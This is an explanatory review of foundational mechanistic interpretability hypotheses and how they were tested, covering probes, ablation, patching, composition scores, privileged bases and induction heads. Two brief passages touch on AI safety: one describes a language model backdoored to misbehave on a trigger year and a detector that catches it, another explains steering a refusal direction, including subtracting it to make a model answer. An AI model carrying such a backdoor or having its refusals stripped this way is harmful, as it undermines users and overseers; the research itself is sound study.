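# Foundational interpretability hypotheses: which have been tested and what the tests found

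## What do the hypotheses say, and what counts as a test?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training itself sets a network's millions or billions of numerical weights, so nobody writes the resulting program and it can't be read like source code. To recover that program, researchers need some idea of what to look for. Five papers published between 2020 and 2023, one from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, supplied most of the field's working assumptions: that networks represent concepts as directions, that they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and that small recurring circuits carry out their behaviours. Much later work builds on these ideas. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods up to mid-2026, still describes the field's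 core hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven".

### Inside a transformer

Most of the claims concern the transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is called an activation vector. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

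Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives the current token and every earlier one a weight, mixes their vectors in proportion to those weights, and sends a transformed version of the mixture to the current position. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. Heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream, which is the running sum at each position of the token's embedding and all earlier components' outputs. After the last layer, the network converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

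Much of what follows uses the idea of a direction. For example, an activation vector with two entries, (3, 1), extends 2.6 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), because 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If that direction stands for "this text is in French", the network represents French with a strength of 2.6 at that point. A single neuron is the special case where the direction has only one nonzero entry, such as (1, 0).

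### The claims

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims after a long study of the image classifier InceptionV1. The first is that features, roughly the properties of the input that a network represents, are the network's fundamental units and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The researchers called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which biologists still accept and one of which was badly wrong.

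"Zoom In" gave stronger evidence for some of its claims than for others. It gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, the last being that a curve detector with weights set by hand behaved in much the same way. Its evidence for universality, which it called anecdotal, was that a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, appeared in several vision models.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended the programme to language models. They proposed viewing the residual stream as a "communication channel", because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. They also found a type of attention head, which they named the induction head, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs.

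*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) built on that discovery to propose that induction heads "might constitute the mechanism for the majority of all" in-context learning in large transformers. This is a much stronger claim than that such heads exist. When a sequence contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". The paper defines the heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases can't help. It uses "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, and measures this by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. Many other researchers use the term for picking up a task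 from a few examples in the prompt, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

The remaining claims grew out of attempts to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues reported one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons rule out the simplest way of reading a network, which would be to give each neuron a single label. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains them in two steps. It first holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, an idea now known as the linear representation hypothesis (its strong form covers all features, its weak form some). It then argues that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions,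 but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Using almost perpendicular directions causes interference, because activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. A network can tolerate this interference if most features are absent most of the time.

If superposition hides the features, researchers need a way to extract them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* illustrates the problem with one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research,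 also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, the team decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. They claim that these features are better units of analysis than neurons and, above all, that they are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one thing.

All of these claims depend on the word "feature", which is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in the toy-model paper: any function of the input, a property humans can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues instead require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect behaviour related to it, and they leave open whether it must be a direction.

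The choice matters because it determines what would count as a counterexample. Elhage and colleagues conceded that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be, and one can redescribe some apparently non-linear representations as linear ones with more exotic features. This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A test is informative only if the researcher specifies in advance which concept is at issue and what would count as the network representing it.

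### What each kind of evidence can show

Olah and colleagues thought claims about circuits were easier to test than claims about whole networks. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of check the last of three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. If the check fails, the description may be wrong, or the researcher may have divided the network into the wrong parts.

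Some of the support for these hypotheses comes from the architecture rather than from experiments. The residual stream is a sum by design, so a later layer can read what an earlier layer added, as long as nothing in between has cancelled it. Elhage and colleagues made a similar argument for linear representations. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and when a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step. These arguments show that a network could easily work this way, but not that training made it do so.

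A toy model comes a little closer to a test. The researcher invents the features, trains a very small network on data made from them, and checks how the network stores them. This works because the researcher knows the true features, which nobody knows for a language model trained on text from the web. A toy model can prove that a phenomenon is possible and identify the conditions under which it occurs, but it can't show whether large models meet those conditions. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their results that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

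#### Observation and null baselines

So researchers have to look at trained models. The simplest way is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and see what they have in common. A more systematic way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. To test whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, a researcher records its activation vectors on a few thousand sentences, labels each word, and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy on new sentences means that the information is present in the activations.

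If a probe can accurately predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations, that doesn't mean the model uses this information. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing downstream depending on it. The probe may also have picked up a correlate, such as word frequency, which differs between parts of speech. Barez and colleagues note that low accuracy isn't decisive either, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for a simple probe. A more powerful probe might find it, but might also compute the property itself.

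For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in its prompt. A simple linear detector on the model's activations ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. That might be enough for someone building an alarm, but it explains little about how the model produces the bad behaviour.

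To interpret a probe's accuracy, researchers need a null baseline, which is the same measurement made on something that should fail it. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced one for probes in 2019. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, trained the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If a probe scores 95% on nouns and verbs but 90% on random labels, the 95% mostly reflects the probe's capacity to memorise. Other null baselines use an untrained network, or random directions in place of the ones the researcher found.

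Beating a null baseline rules out that the method would have found the pattern anywhere, but it doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is correct, and a weak baseline is easy to beat. Researchers often haven't tried even this basic comparison. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability methods come without any systematic comparison with random activations, individual neurons or purely behavioural tests.

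#### Interventions on a trained model

To find out whether a model uses something inside it, researchers have to intervene on that thing. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros, its average value or noise, and check what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers. In small models, ablating induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning.

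It is possible to ablate a direction as well as a component. For an activation vector *h* and a direction *w*, the researcher subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

With the vector (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from above, this leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along the direction, so a linear readout along *w* can no longer detect anything. If the model then gets worse at some task, that is evidence that the information mattered for that task.

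Removing one concept may damage others, so a drop in performance is stronger evidence that the model used the concept if unrelated abilities are unaffected. If performance doesn't change, the model may still have been using the removed component, because networks often have redundant pathways that can carry the same information.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run of the same model. Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 2% after "The capital of France is" and 82% after "The capital of Italy is". If copying one activation vector from the Italy run into the France run raises the probability of "Rome" to 62%, the patch has recovered (62 − 2) / (82 − 2), or three quarters, of the difference. While ablation tests whether a component is necessary, patching comes closer to testing whether the information it carries is sufficient to shift the answer.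 The result holds for the layer, component and token position the researcher chose, and patching elsewhere might have given a different result.

In steering, the researcher adds a direction *v* to the activations *h*, giving *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. In a standard example, the researcher finds a direction for refusal by averaging the activation vectors over prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding this direction pushes the model towards refusing, and subtracting it pushes the model towards answering. This is good evidence that the direction causally influences refusal. But the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use, and a direction found on one task or model may not work on another. Successful steering also doesn't show that the direction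 is the *only* way the model represents refusal.

#### Interventions on training

Ablation, patching and steering all test the finished model. Ablating a head can show that it matters in that model without showing that its formation caused the ability to develop. Testing how the ability developed requires changing the training.

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of induction heads by changing the model's architecture. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the position after it, which is why one-layer models don't form induction heads. The researchers' "smeared key" modification built this copying into the attention computation, so one layer was enough. One-layer models then showed an improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise never show, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier in training.

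This is stronger evidence about causes than any ablation, though changing the architecture can alter other things too. It also takes a lot of compute, since every comparison needs a new training run. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but they had only correlations to support the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

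## Is the residual stream a channel through which layers communicate?

Part of this claim is a fact about the architecture. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the vector *x* that a layer receives at token position *i* is exactly

*x*(*i*) = emb(*i*) + pos(*i*) + Σ Δ(*c*, *i*)

Here emb(*i*) is the embedding of the token at position *i*, pos(*i*) is a vector for the position itself (some models have none), and Δ(*c*, *i*) is the output of component *c* at that position. The sum runs over all components in earlier layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the experiments below, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Leaving aside constant terms, its last layer receives a sum of 145 vectors: two embeddings, 132 head outputs and 11 MLP outputs.

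A component reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix *R*. The stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results. The input to any head or neuron therefore splits exactly into contributions from earlier components, including ones many layers back. If three earlier components contribute 2, 1.5 and −0.5 to a neuron's input, the input is 3. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's output matrix and a later layer's input matrix "virtual weights", because it works like a direct connection between the two layers.

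The residual stream is additive, but the model as a whole isn't linear, so a neuron's input can be split exactly into contributions from earlier components, but its output can't. Suppose a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero receives contributions of 2 and −3. It outputs 0, and there is no good way to say how much of that 0 came from each. Each term in the stream's sum also depends on the terms before it, so removing one component's output changes what later components add.

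Layer normalisation complicates this further. Before a component reads the stream, most transformers subtract the average of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation σ, multiply each entry by a learned constant and add another. Researchers can fold every step except the division into the reading matrix and the constant terms, because those steps are the same for every input. The division can't be folded in because σ depends on the whole stream. If one component writes a vector so large that σ doubles, the next component reads all the other contributions at half their previous size. The split is still exact for a given input, but researchers can't use it alone to predict what would happen if one of the contributions were different.

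All of this follows from how engineers build transformers, so no experiment could refute it. The empirical claims are about how trained models use the stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested that components can send different information to different places by using different subspaces, meaning different sets of directions. In a small model, they found a pair of heads that seemed to pass a particular message. They also argued that no coordinate axis of the stream should be special.

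The first of these can't be true in its strictest form. Each attention head in GPT-2 small writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Twelve heads could fill the 768-dimensional stream without overlapping, but the model has 144. Unless most heads use only a few of their 64 dimensions, their subspaces must overlap, and the neurons also write to the same stream. The remaining questions are how much components overlap and whether the ones that overlap are the ones that need to communicate.

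### The composition score

To measure this, Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score. For a writer with output matrix *W* and a later reader with input matrix *R*, it is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 0 means that the reader is blind to everything the writer can write. A score of 1 means that each uses a single direction and it is the same one. For two neurons, which each read and write along one direction, the score is just the size of the cosine of the angle between them. A neuron that writes along (0.6, 0.8) and one that reads along (1, 0) score 0.6.

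An earlier head can affect a later one by changing its queries, keys or values. The later head compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions to determine how much to attend to each, and the values are the information it moves. Researchers call these effects query, key and value composition, and each has its own score.

A score means little until one knows what unrelated components would get. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, worked this out exactly. The squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions the reader uses and the directions the writer uses, with weights that sum to one:

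*C*² = Σ *p*ₖ *q*ₗ cos²θₖₗ

The weight *p*ₖ is the share of the reader's strength in its *k*-th direction, and *q*ₗ is the same for the writer. The squared cosines between a unit vector and the *d* axes of a *d*-dimensional space add up to 1. If we rotate one side at random, each squared cosine therefore averages 1/*d* by symmetry. *C*² is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so E[*C*²] = 1/*d* whatever the weights are.

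For GPT-2 small, *d* is 768, so *C*² averages 0.0013 by chance and a typical *C* is about 0.036. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, a typical *C* is about 0.016. A score of 0.03 is therefore slightly below chance in GPT-2 small and about twice chance in Pythia-6.9B. How much *C*² varies around its average depends on the components. Two neurons can score far from the average by chance, while a writer that spreads its output evenly over every direction gets exactly 1/*d* under any rotation. Wang also has an exact formula for this variation, and can therefore calculate how many standard deviations each pair lies from chance.

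### Channels between particular heads

Elhage and colleagues first used the score on a two-layer model without MLPs, subtracting the score that random matrices of the same shape would get. (A bug distorted their original chart, which they later corrected.) They reported only one significant kind of composition, in which one first-layer head fed the keys of several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. The first-layer head was a "previous-token" head, which mostly attends to the token just before the current one.

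The score worked less well in GPT-2 small, a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied it to pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. The researchers suspected that the messages used only a small part of each head's output, so averaging over the whole head obscured them. They split each head into 64 pieces using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction, and they scored the pieces separately.

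Merullo and colleagues' main example comes from sentences like "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A "mover" head in the tenth layer copies a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads in the eighth and ninth layers steer it away from the repeated name. One piece of one inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's pieces. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant piece. They found a similar channel, but with two dimensions, from a head that detects repeated words to the values of the inhibition heads.

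They then checked that the model uses these channels. Deleting the top-scoring piece generally cut the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although one of the four inhibition heads showed little effect. In a second test, they replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along the channel and varied its length and sign. The sign determined whether the mover head avoided the first name or the second, regardless of what the names were. Vectors from random heads, or from other pieces of the same heads, didn't have this effect.

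This is good evidence that particular heads pass particular messages. An item's position in a list seems to be one of those messages more generally. Merullo and colleagues found a three-dimensional subspace that the model uses to index list items, and it gets crowded as lists grow. Intervening on this mechanism often improved the model's accuracy at recalling an item by more than 20%.

Merullo and colleagues didn't find a low-dimensional channel for key composition, however. They tested the connection from a previous-token head to an induction head, the same kind of connection that stood out in the two-layer model. A plausible reason they found no such channel is that this connection has to carry more information. One dimension can encode whether a name came first or second, but an induction head needs the identity of the previous token, out of tens of thousands, and that may take many dimensions.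 If so, the channel exists but isn't narrow. They tested only one example of each type of composition, all in small models, so their results are weak evidence of how common narrow channels are.

### A map of every pair

Merullo and colleagues started from heads whose roles they knew. Wang instead scored every pair of components in which the output of one could feed into the other, in seven models from three families. The largest model was Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small alone has 630 million such pairs, most of them pairs of neurons.

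In each trained model, between 70% and 89% of the scores for pairs of heads were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with 4–5% in untrained networks. So training rather than the architecture orients the heads relative to one another.

In GPT-2 small, 34% of these pairs' key-composition scores and 65% of their value-composition scores were significantly below chance. A low score means that the later head reads directions the earlier head largely does not write to, which supports the idea of separate subspaces. The separation also takes time to learn. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key-composition scores were already above chance after 1,000 training steps, and none were below. Low key-composition scores appeared only between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and reached 27% by the end of training.

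Still, random rotation is an easy baseline to beat. If all of a model's heads favour the same few directions for some general reason, nearly every pair will beat chance, even if no pair communicates specifically. Wang therefore counts a pair as connected only if it stands out from other pairs of the same type and the same distance apart in the model. Only 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small meet this stricter standard, or just under 4%. These connections are often long, with 12.5% of pairs eleven layers apart connected, compared with 6% of pairs in adjacent layers.

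The map also recovered a known circuit. In GPT-2 small, the strongest key-composition writer into each of the five induction heads was the same previous-token head, as the theory of induction heads predicts. An algorithm that groups densely connected heads put all five induction heads in one group of 30. Wang tested the group on text made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the copy only by looking back, so the drop in prediction error from the random tokens to their copy measures copying. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of that drop, while freezing random sets of the same size typically removed about 2%. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

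Wang describes this as recovering the circuit "blind", which is only partly right. The scores come from the weights alone, but Wang needed to know which heads were induction heads to choose the right group for the test. The other groups have no known function. The groups are also less specific in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the group containing most of the induction heads has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

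#### Deleting two dimensions

Wang also tested whether copying depends on directions that many heads share. Adding up the scores of every attention matrix and the embedding and output matrices gives the directions that the whole model reads and writes most. From the top ten, Wang picked the two with the most information about position relative to tokens, since copying depends on matching positions. (In the Pythia models, which have no position vectors, this step needed activations as well as weights.) Wang then removed both directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the output. In six models, this destroyed 82–96% of the copying ability. In Pythia-6.9B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, it destroyed 89.5%. Removing a random pair of dimensions destroyed at most 3%.

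But the deletion also did a lot of other damage, raising the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. An increase of one nat means that the model gives the correct next token, on average, about 2.7 times less probability. In the three Pythia models, the error rose by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives an error of about 10.8 nats, so these models could hardly predict text at all, and it isn't surprising that they couldn't copy either. The result is more informative for the GPT-2 models, where the error rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats.

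This pair of dimensions is not unique either. The table compares Wang's directions with two alternatives, the two directions along which activations vary most and the two coordinates with the largest values. For each pair, it gives the share of copying ability destroyed, to the nearest percent, followed by the increase in error on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Wang's directions | Directions of most variation | Largest coordinates |
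|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% / +1.6 | 87% / +7.0 | 58% / +4.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 83% / +3.4 | 89% / +7.7 | 71% / +5.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 82% / +1.3 | 87% / +3.4 | −19% / +1.8 |
| Pythia-160m | 96% / +8.1 | 42% / +3.8 | 35% / +2.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86% / +9.7 | 78% / +7.2 | 84% / +6.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% / +8.6 | 85% / +8.2 | 37% / +8.4 |

Wang left out the seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because removing even a random pair of dimensions destroyed 60–98% of its copying. In the GPT-2 models, Wang's directions seem more specific to copying than the alternatives. But if two dimensions matter this much to so many heads, the picture of many private channels is incomplete, and some directions look more like public ones.

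### Possible channels and actual traffic

A map made from weights shows which messages *could* pass, and Wang calls it a map of "potential connectivity, not traffic". A high score means that a reader would respond if the writer wrote along the directions they share. It doesn't show that the writer ever does so on real text, that the reader's response affects the output, or that no component in between cancels the message. A low score doesn't rule out a channel, since Merullo and colleagues found narrow channels that the score for whole heads had missed.

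In GPT-2 small, 2,066 of the 623 million neuron pairs have a cosine above 0.5, when none would be expected by chance. Wang measured the activations of these pairs on ordinary text and found a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This fits with messages passing between them, although two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same words. The ablations are causal, but they remove whole heads or directions, so they don't isolate the link between one writer and one reader. The interventions on inhibition heads come closer to isolating such a link, because they changed what passed along one channel and measured the response of a specific head.

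Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, traced one signal between layers in a larger model, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMa2. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to do in a given context still has to attend to something. Many heads attend to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Cancedda found that an early MLP layer writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely within the 5% of directions that have the least effect on the model's predicted tokens. Later heads use this vector to direct attention they don't need elsewhere to the first token.

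To test this, Cancedda swapped parts of the stream between different texts, which changes every position except the first. Including the low-effect directions in the swap made no special difference. But when Cancedda filtered the stream at the first token only, prediction error dropped sharply once the filter let those directions through. With them intact, removing a quarter of the stream's other directions after one layer raised the error only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats.

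The same study has the clearest evidence of erasure. Elhage and colleagues expected space in the stream to be scarce, and found hints in the weights that some neurons and heads free it up by writing the negative of what they read. For example, some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Cancedda observed erasure in the activations. The large vector stays at the first token until the last few layers, where MLP layers and heads erase it and then write a prediction of the next token in its place. This shows that later layers can delete an earlier message, but it is one unusual vector at one position, so it doesn't establish that models routinely manage the stream like a computer's memory.

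### Are some axes special?

The argument that no axis is special is based on symmetry. Components read and write the stream through matrices, so if one rotated the stream and adjusted all of these matrices to match, the model would compute the same thing with different coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect any single entry of the vector, such as the 447th, to mean anything. Barez and colleagues still make this argument in their 2026 review.

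Trained models don't look like this. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed the pattern in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20–60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The paper also introduced a test that doesn't depend on a threshold. If features lie along random directions, the entries of an activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how often extreme values occur) of 3. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

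Something must break the symmetry, and they ruled out two possible causes. The first was layer normalisation, which treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. A model using a version without this difference had outliers just as large. The second was rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. Randomly rotating a trained model barely changed its performance, and models that had to pass everything through fixed random rotations during training did as well as normal ones. The stream itself had a kurtosis of about 3 in those models, so transformers evidently don't need special axes, even though they usually develop them.

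The remaining candidate was Adam, the algorithm most developers use to adjust a network's weights during training. Adam scales the adjustment to each weight by that weight's own history, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but didn't test it. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, by Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus, tested it by training the same model twice on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method that has no preferred axes, it stayed level with the bell curve, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. The comparison is clean, but it covers only one model with 12 million parameters, and training without Adam is so slow that the comparison would be hard to repeat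 at scale.

So the symmetry argument holds for the architecture but not for trained models. The special axes also persist across layers. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, looked for coordinates with unusually large weights in 11 models. In LLaMA-2-7B, attention heads in all 32 layers write unusually strongly to coordinate 1512. Dewage and colleagues call such coordinates candidate communication channels, but they didn't test the effect of deleting them.

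In Wang's comparison, removing the two largest coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream raised the model's error on ordinary text by 4.2 nats, while removing two random dimensions raised it by 0.1. These coordinates also affect standard ways of analysing the stream. In five of the six models, the two directions of greatest variation in the activations were nearly the same as the two largest coordinates, so a researcher who used those directions to find a model's main concepts would mostly find its outliers.

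## Do induction heads exist and work as described?

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads function in a very small model, where they are paired with previous-token heads. Wang later recovered the same pairing from GPT-2 small's weights. It is easier to test whether larger models contain this mechanism than whether it drives in-context learning in general.

### The mechanism

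Take the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. C followed B last time, so a good guess for the next token is C. The mechanism makes this guess in two steps. First, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, where it works like a label:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Label (the token before) | none | A | B | C | A |

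Second, the induction head at position 5 compares the token there, B, with the labels at earlier positions. The label at position 3 matches, so the head attends to that position and raises the score of its token, C.

This takes two layers because a head's attention from one position to another depends only on the vectors at those two positions. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 contains the token C and perhaps its position, but nothing about B. A head at position 5 therefore can't pick out position 3 as the position to attend to until an earlier layer has written the label.

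Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a second route that uses position vectors. At position 5, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous B, at position 2, and copies its position vector. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 3. This route also needs two layers, but no previous-token head.

### How to recognise an induction head

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by two properties, which they measured on random tokens. *Prefix matching* means that the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *Copying* means that the head raises the score of whatever token it attends to. The prefix-matching score measures the first property. For *N* random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, it is

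score = (1/*N*) Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1)

where *a*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position *j* from position *i*, and the sum runs over the positions in the second copy. In the example above, *N* is 3, so the head at position 5 should attend to position 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long sequence scores close to 0.

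Researchers use different versions of this test, so scores from different papers aren't exactly comparable. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a 25-token sequence, while *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used two copies of a 1,000-token sequence.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the prefix-matching score is enough on its own, since it ignores copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that it is, because nearly all heads contribute to copying, so measuring copying doesn't single out induction heads. But Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes well and then *lower* the logit of the token they attend to. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a score based only on the attention pattern was also worse than a measure of the whole head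 at finding the training examples that promote induction. A high prefix-matching score is good evidence that a head attends to the right token, but not that it copies that token.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

Elhage and colleagues derived the mechanism from the weights of a single two-layer model without MLPs. In such a model, one can multiply the matrices together and follow a token's influence from its embedding to the output. Let *e*(*t*) be the embedding of token *t*, let *P* be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to what it copies, and let *Q* and *K* be the induction head's query and key matrices. Ignoring everything else in the stream, the induction head's attention from position *i* to position *j* depends on

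*Q e*(*t*ᵢ) · *K P e*(*t*ⱼ₋₁)

This expression contains the token before position *j*, but not the token at *j* itself. Calculating it for every pair of tokens gives a square table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. If the theory is right, the diagonal entries, where the two tokens are the same, should be large. A second table shows how much attending to each token raises the score of every possible next token. Its diagonal entries should be large too, since the head is supposed to copy.

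These tables are far too big to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked at their eigenvalues, which add up to the sum of the diagonal. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both tables. The researchers had picked out these heads partly for their strong connection to the previous-token head, but that didn't guarantee the result, because a strong connection could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token, so the researchers also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended where the theory predicted.

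Stricter tests showed that this account is incomplete even for two-layer models. When Elhage and colleagues corrected the bug in their composition chart, they found that two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, rather than just the last one. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing the heads' attention patterns with idealised versions. He scored each replacement on a scale from 0%, where the model does as badly as if the head were missing, to 100%, where it does as well as the original. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern limited to the first token and exact matches of one token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

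Redwood Research then tested a hypothesis about the whole mechanism in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing replaces a model's activations with activations from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the hypothesis is correct. If the model gets worse, the hypothesis is incomplete. According to *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work, the simple hypothesis explained 35% of the model's performance. A revised hypothesis explained 86%, after changes that included letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one. So the two steps are real, but trained heads usually match on more than one token of context.

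### Induction heads in larger models

Researchers have reproduced the attention pattern more widely than any other part of the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues found heads with this pattern in every multi-layer model they trained, up to 13 billion parameters. In a comment on their paper, Tom Lieberum reported candidate heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo that met both parts of the definition. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the highest prefix-matching score in each of eight small open models was between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

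There is also good evidence that models use these heads to continue repeated sequences, though it covers fewer models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) put a pair of random tokens, A B, in a 256-token sequence that ended with A, and checked whether the model predicted B. Xu then removed the heads that attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as uniform attention would. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. In every model, from a version of GPT-2 to the billion-parameter models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a group of three to six heads was necessary for the task. But the three largest models got only 1–5% of the sequences right before Xu removed any heads, so removing them could lower accuracy only slightly.

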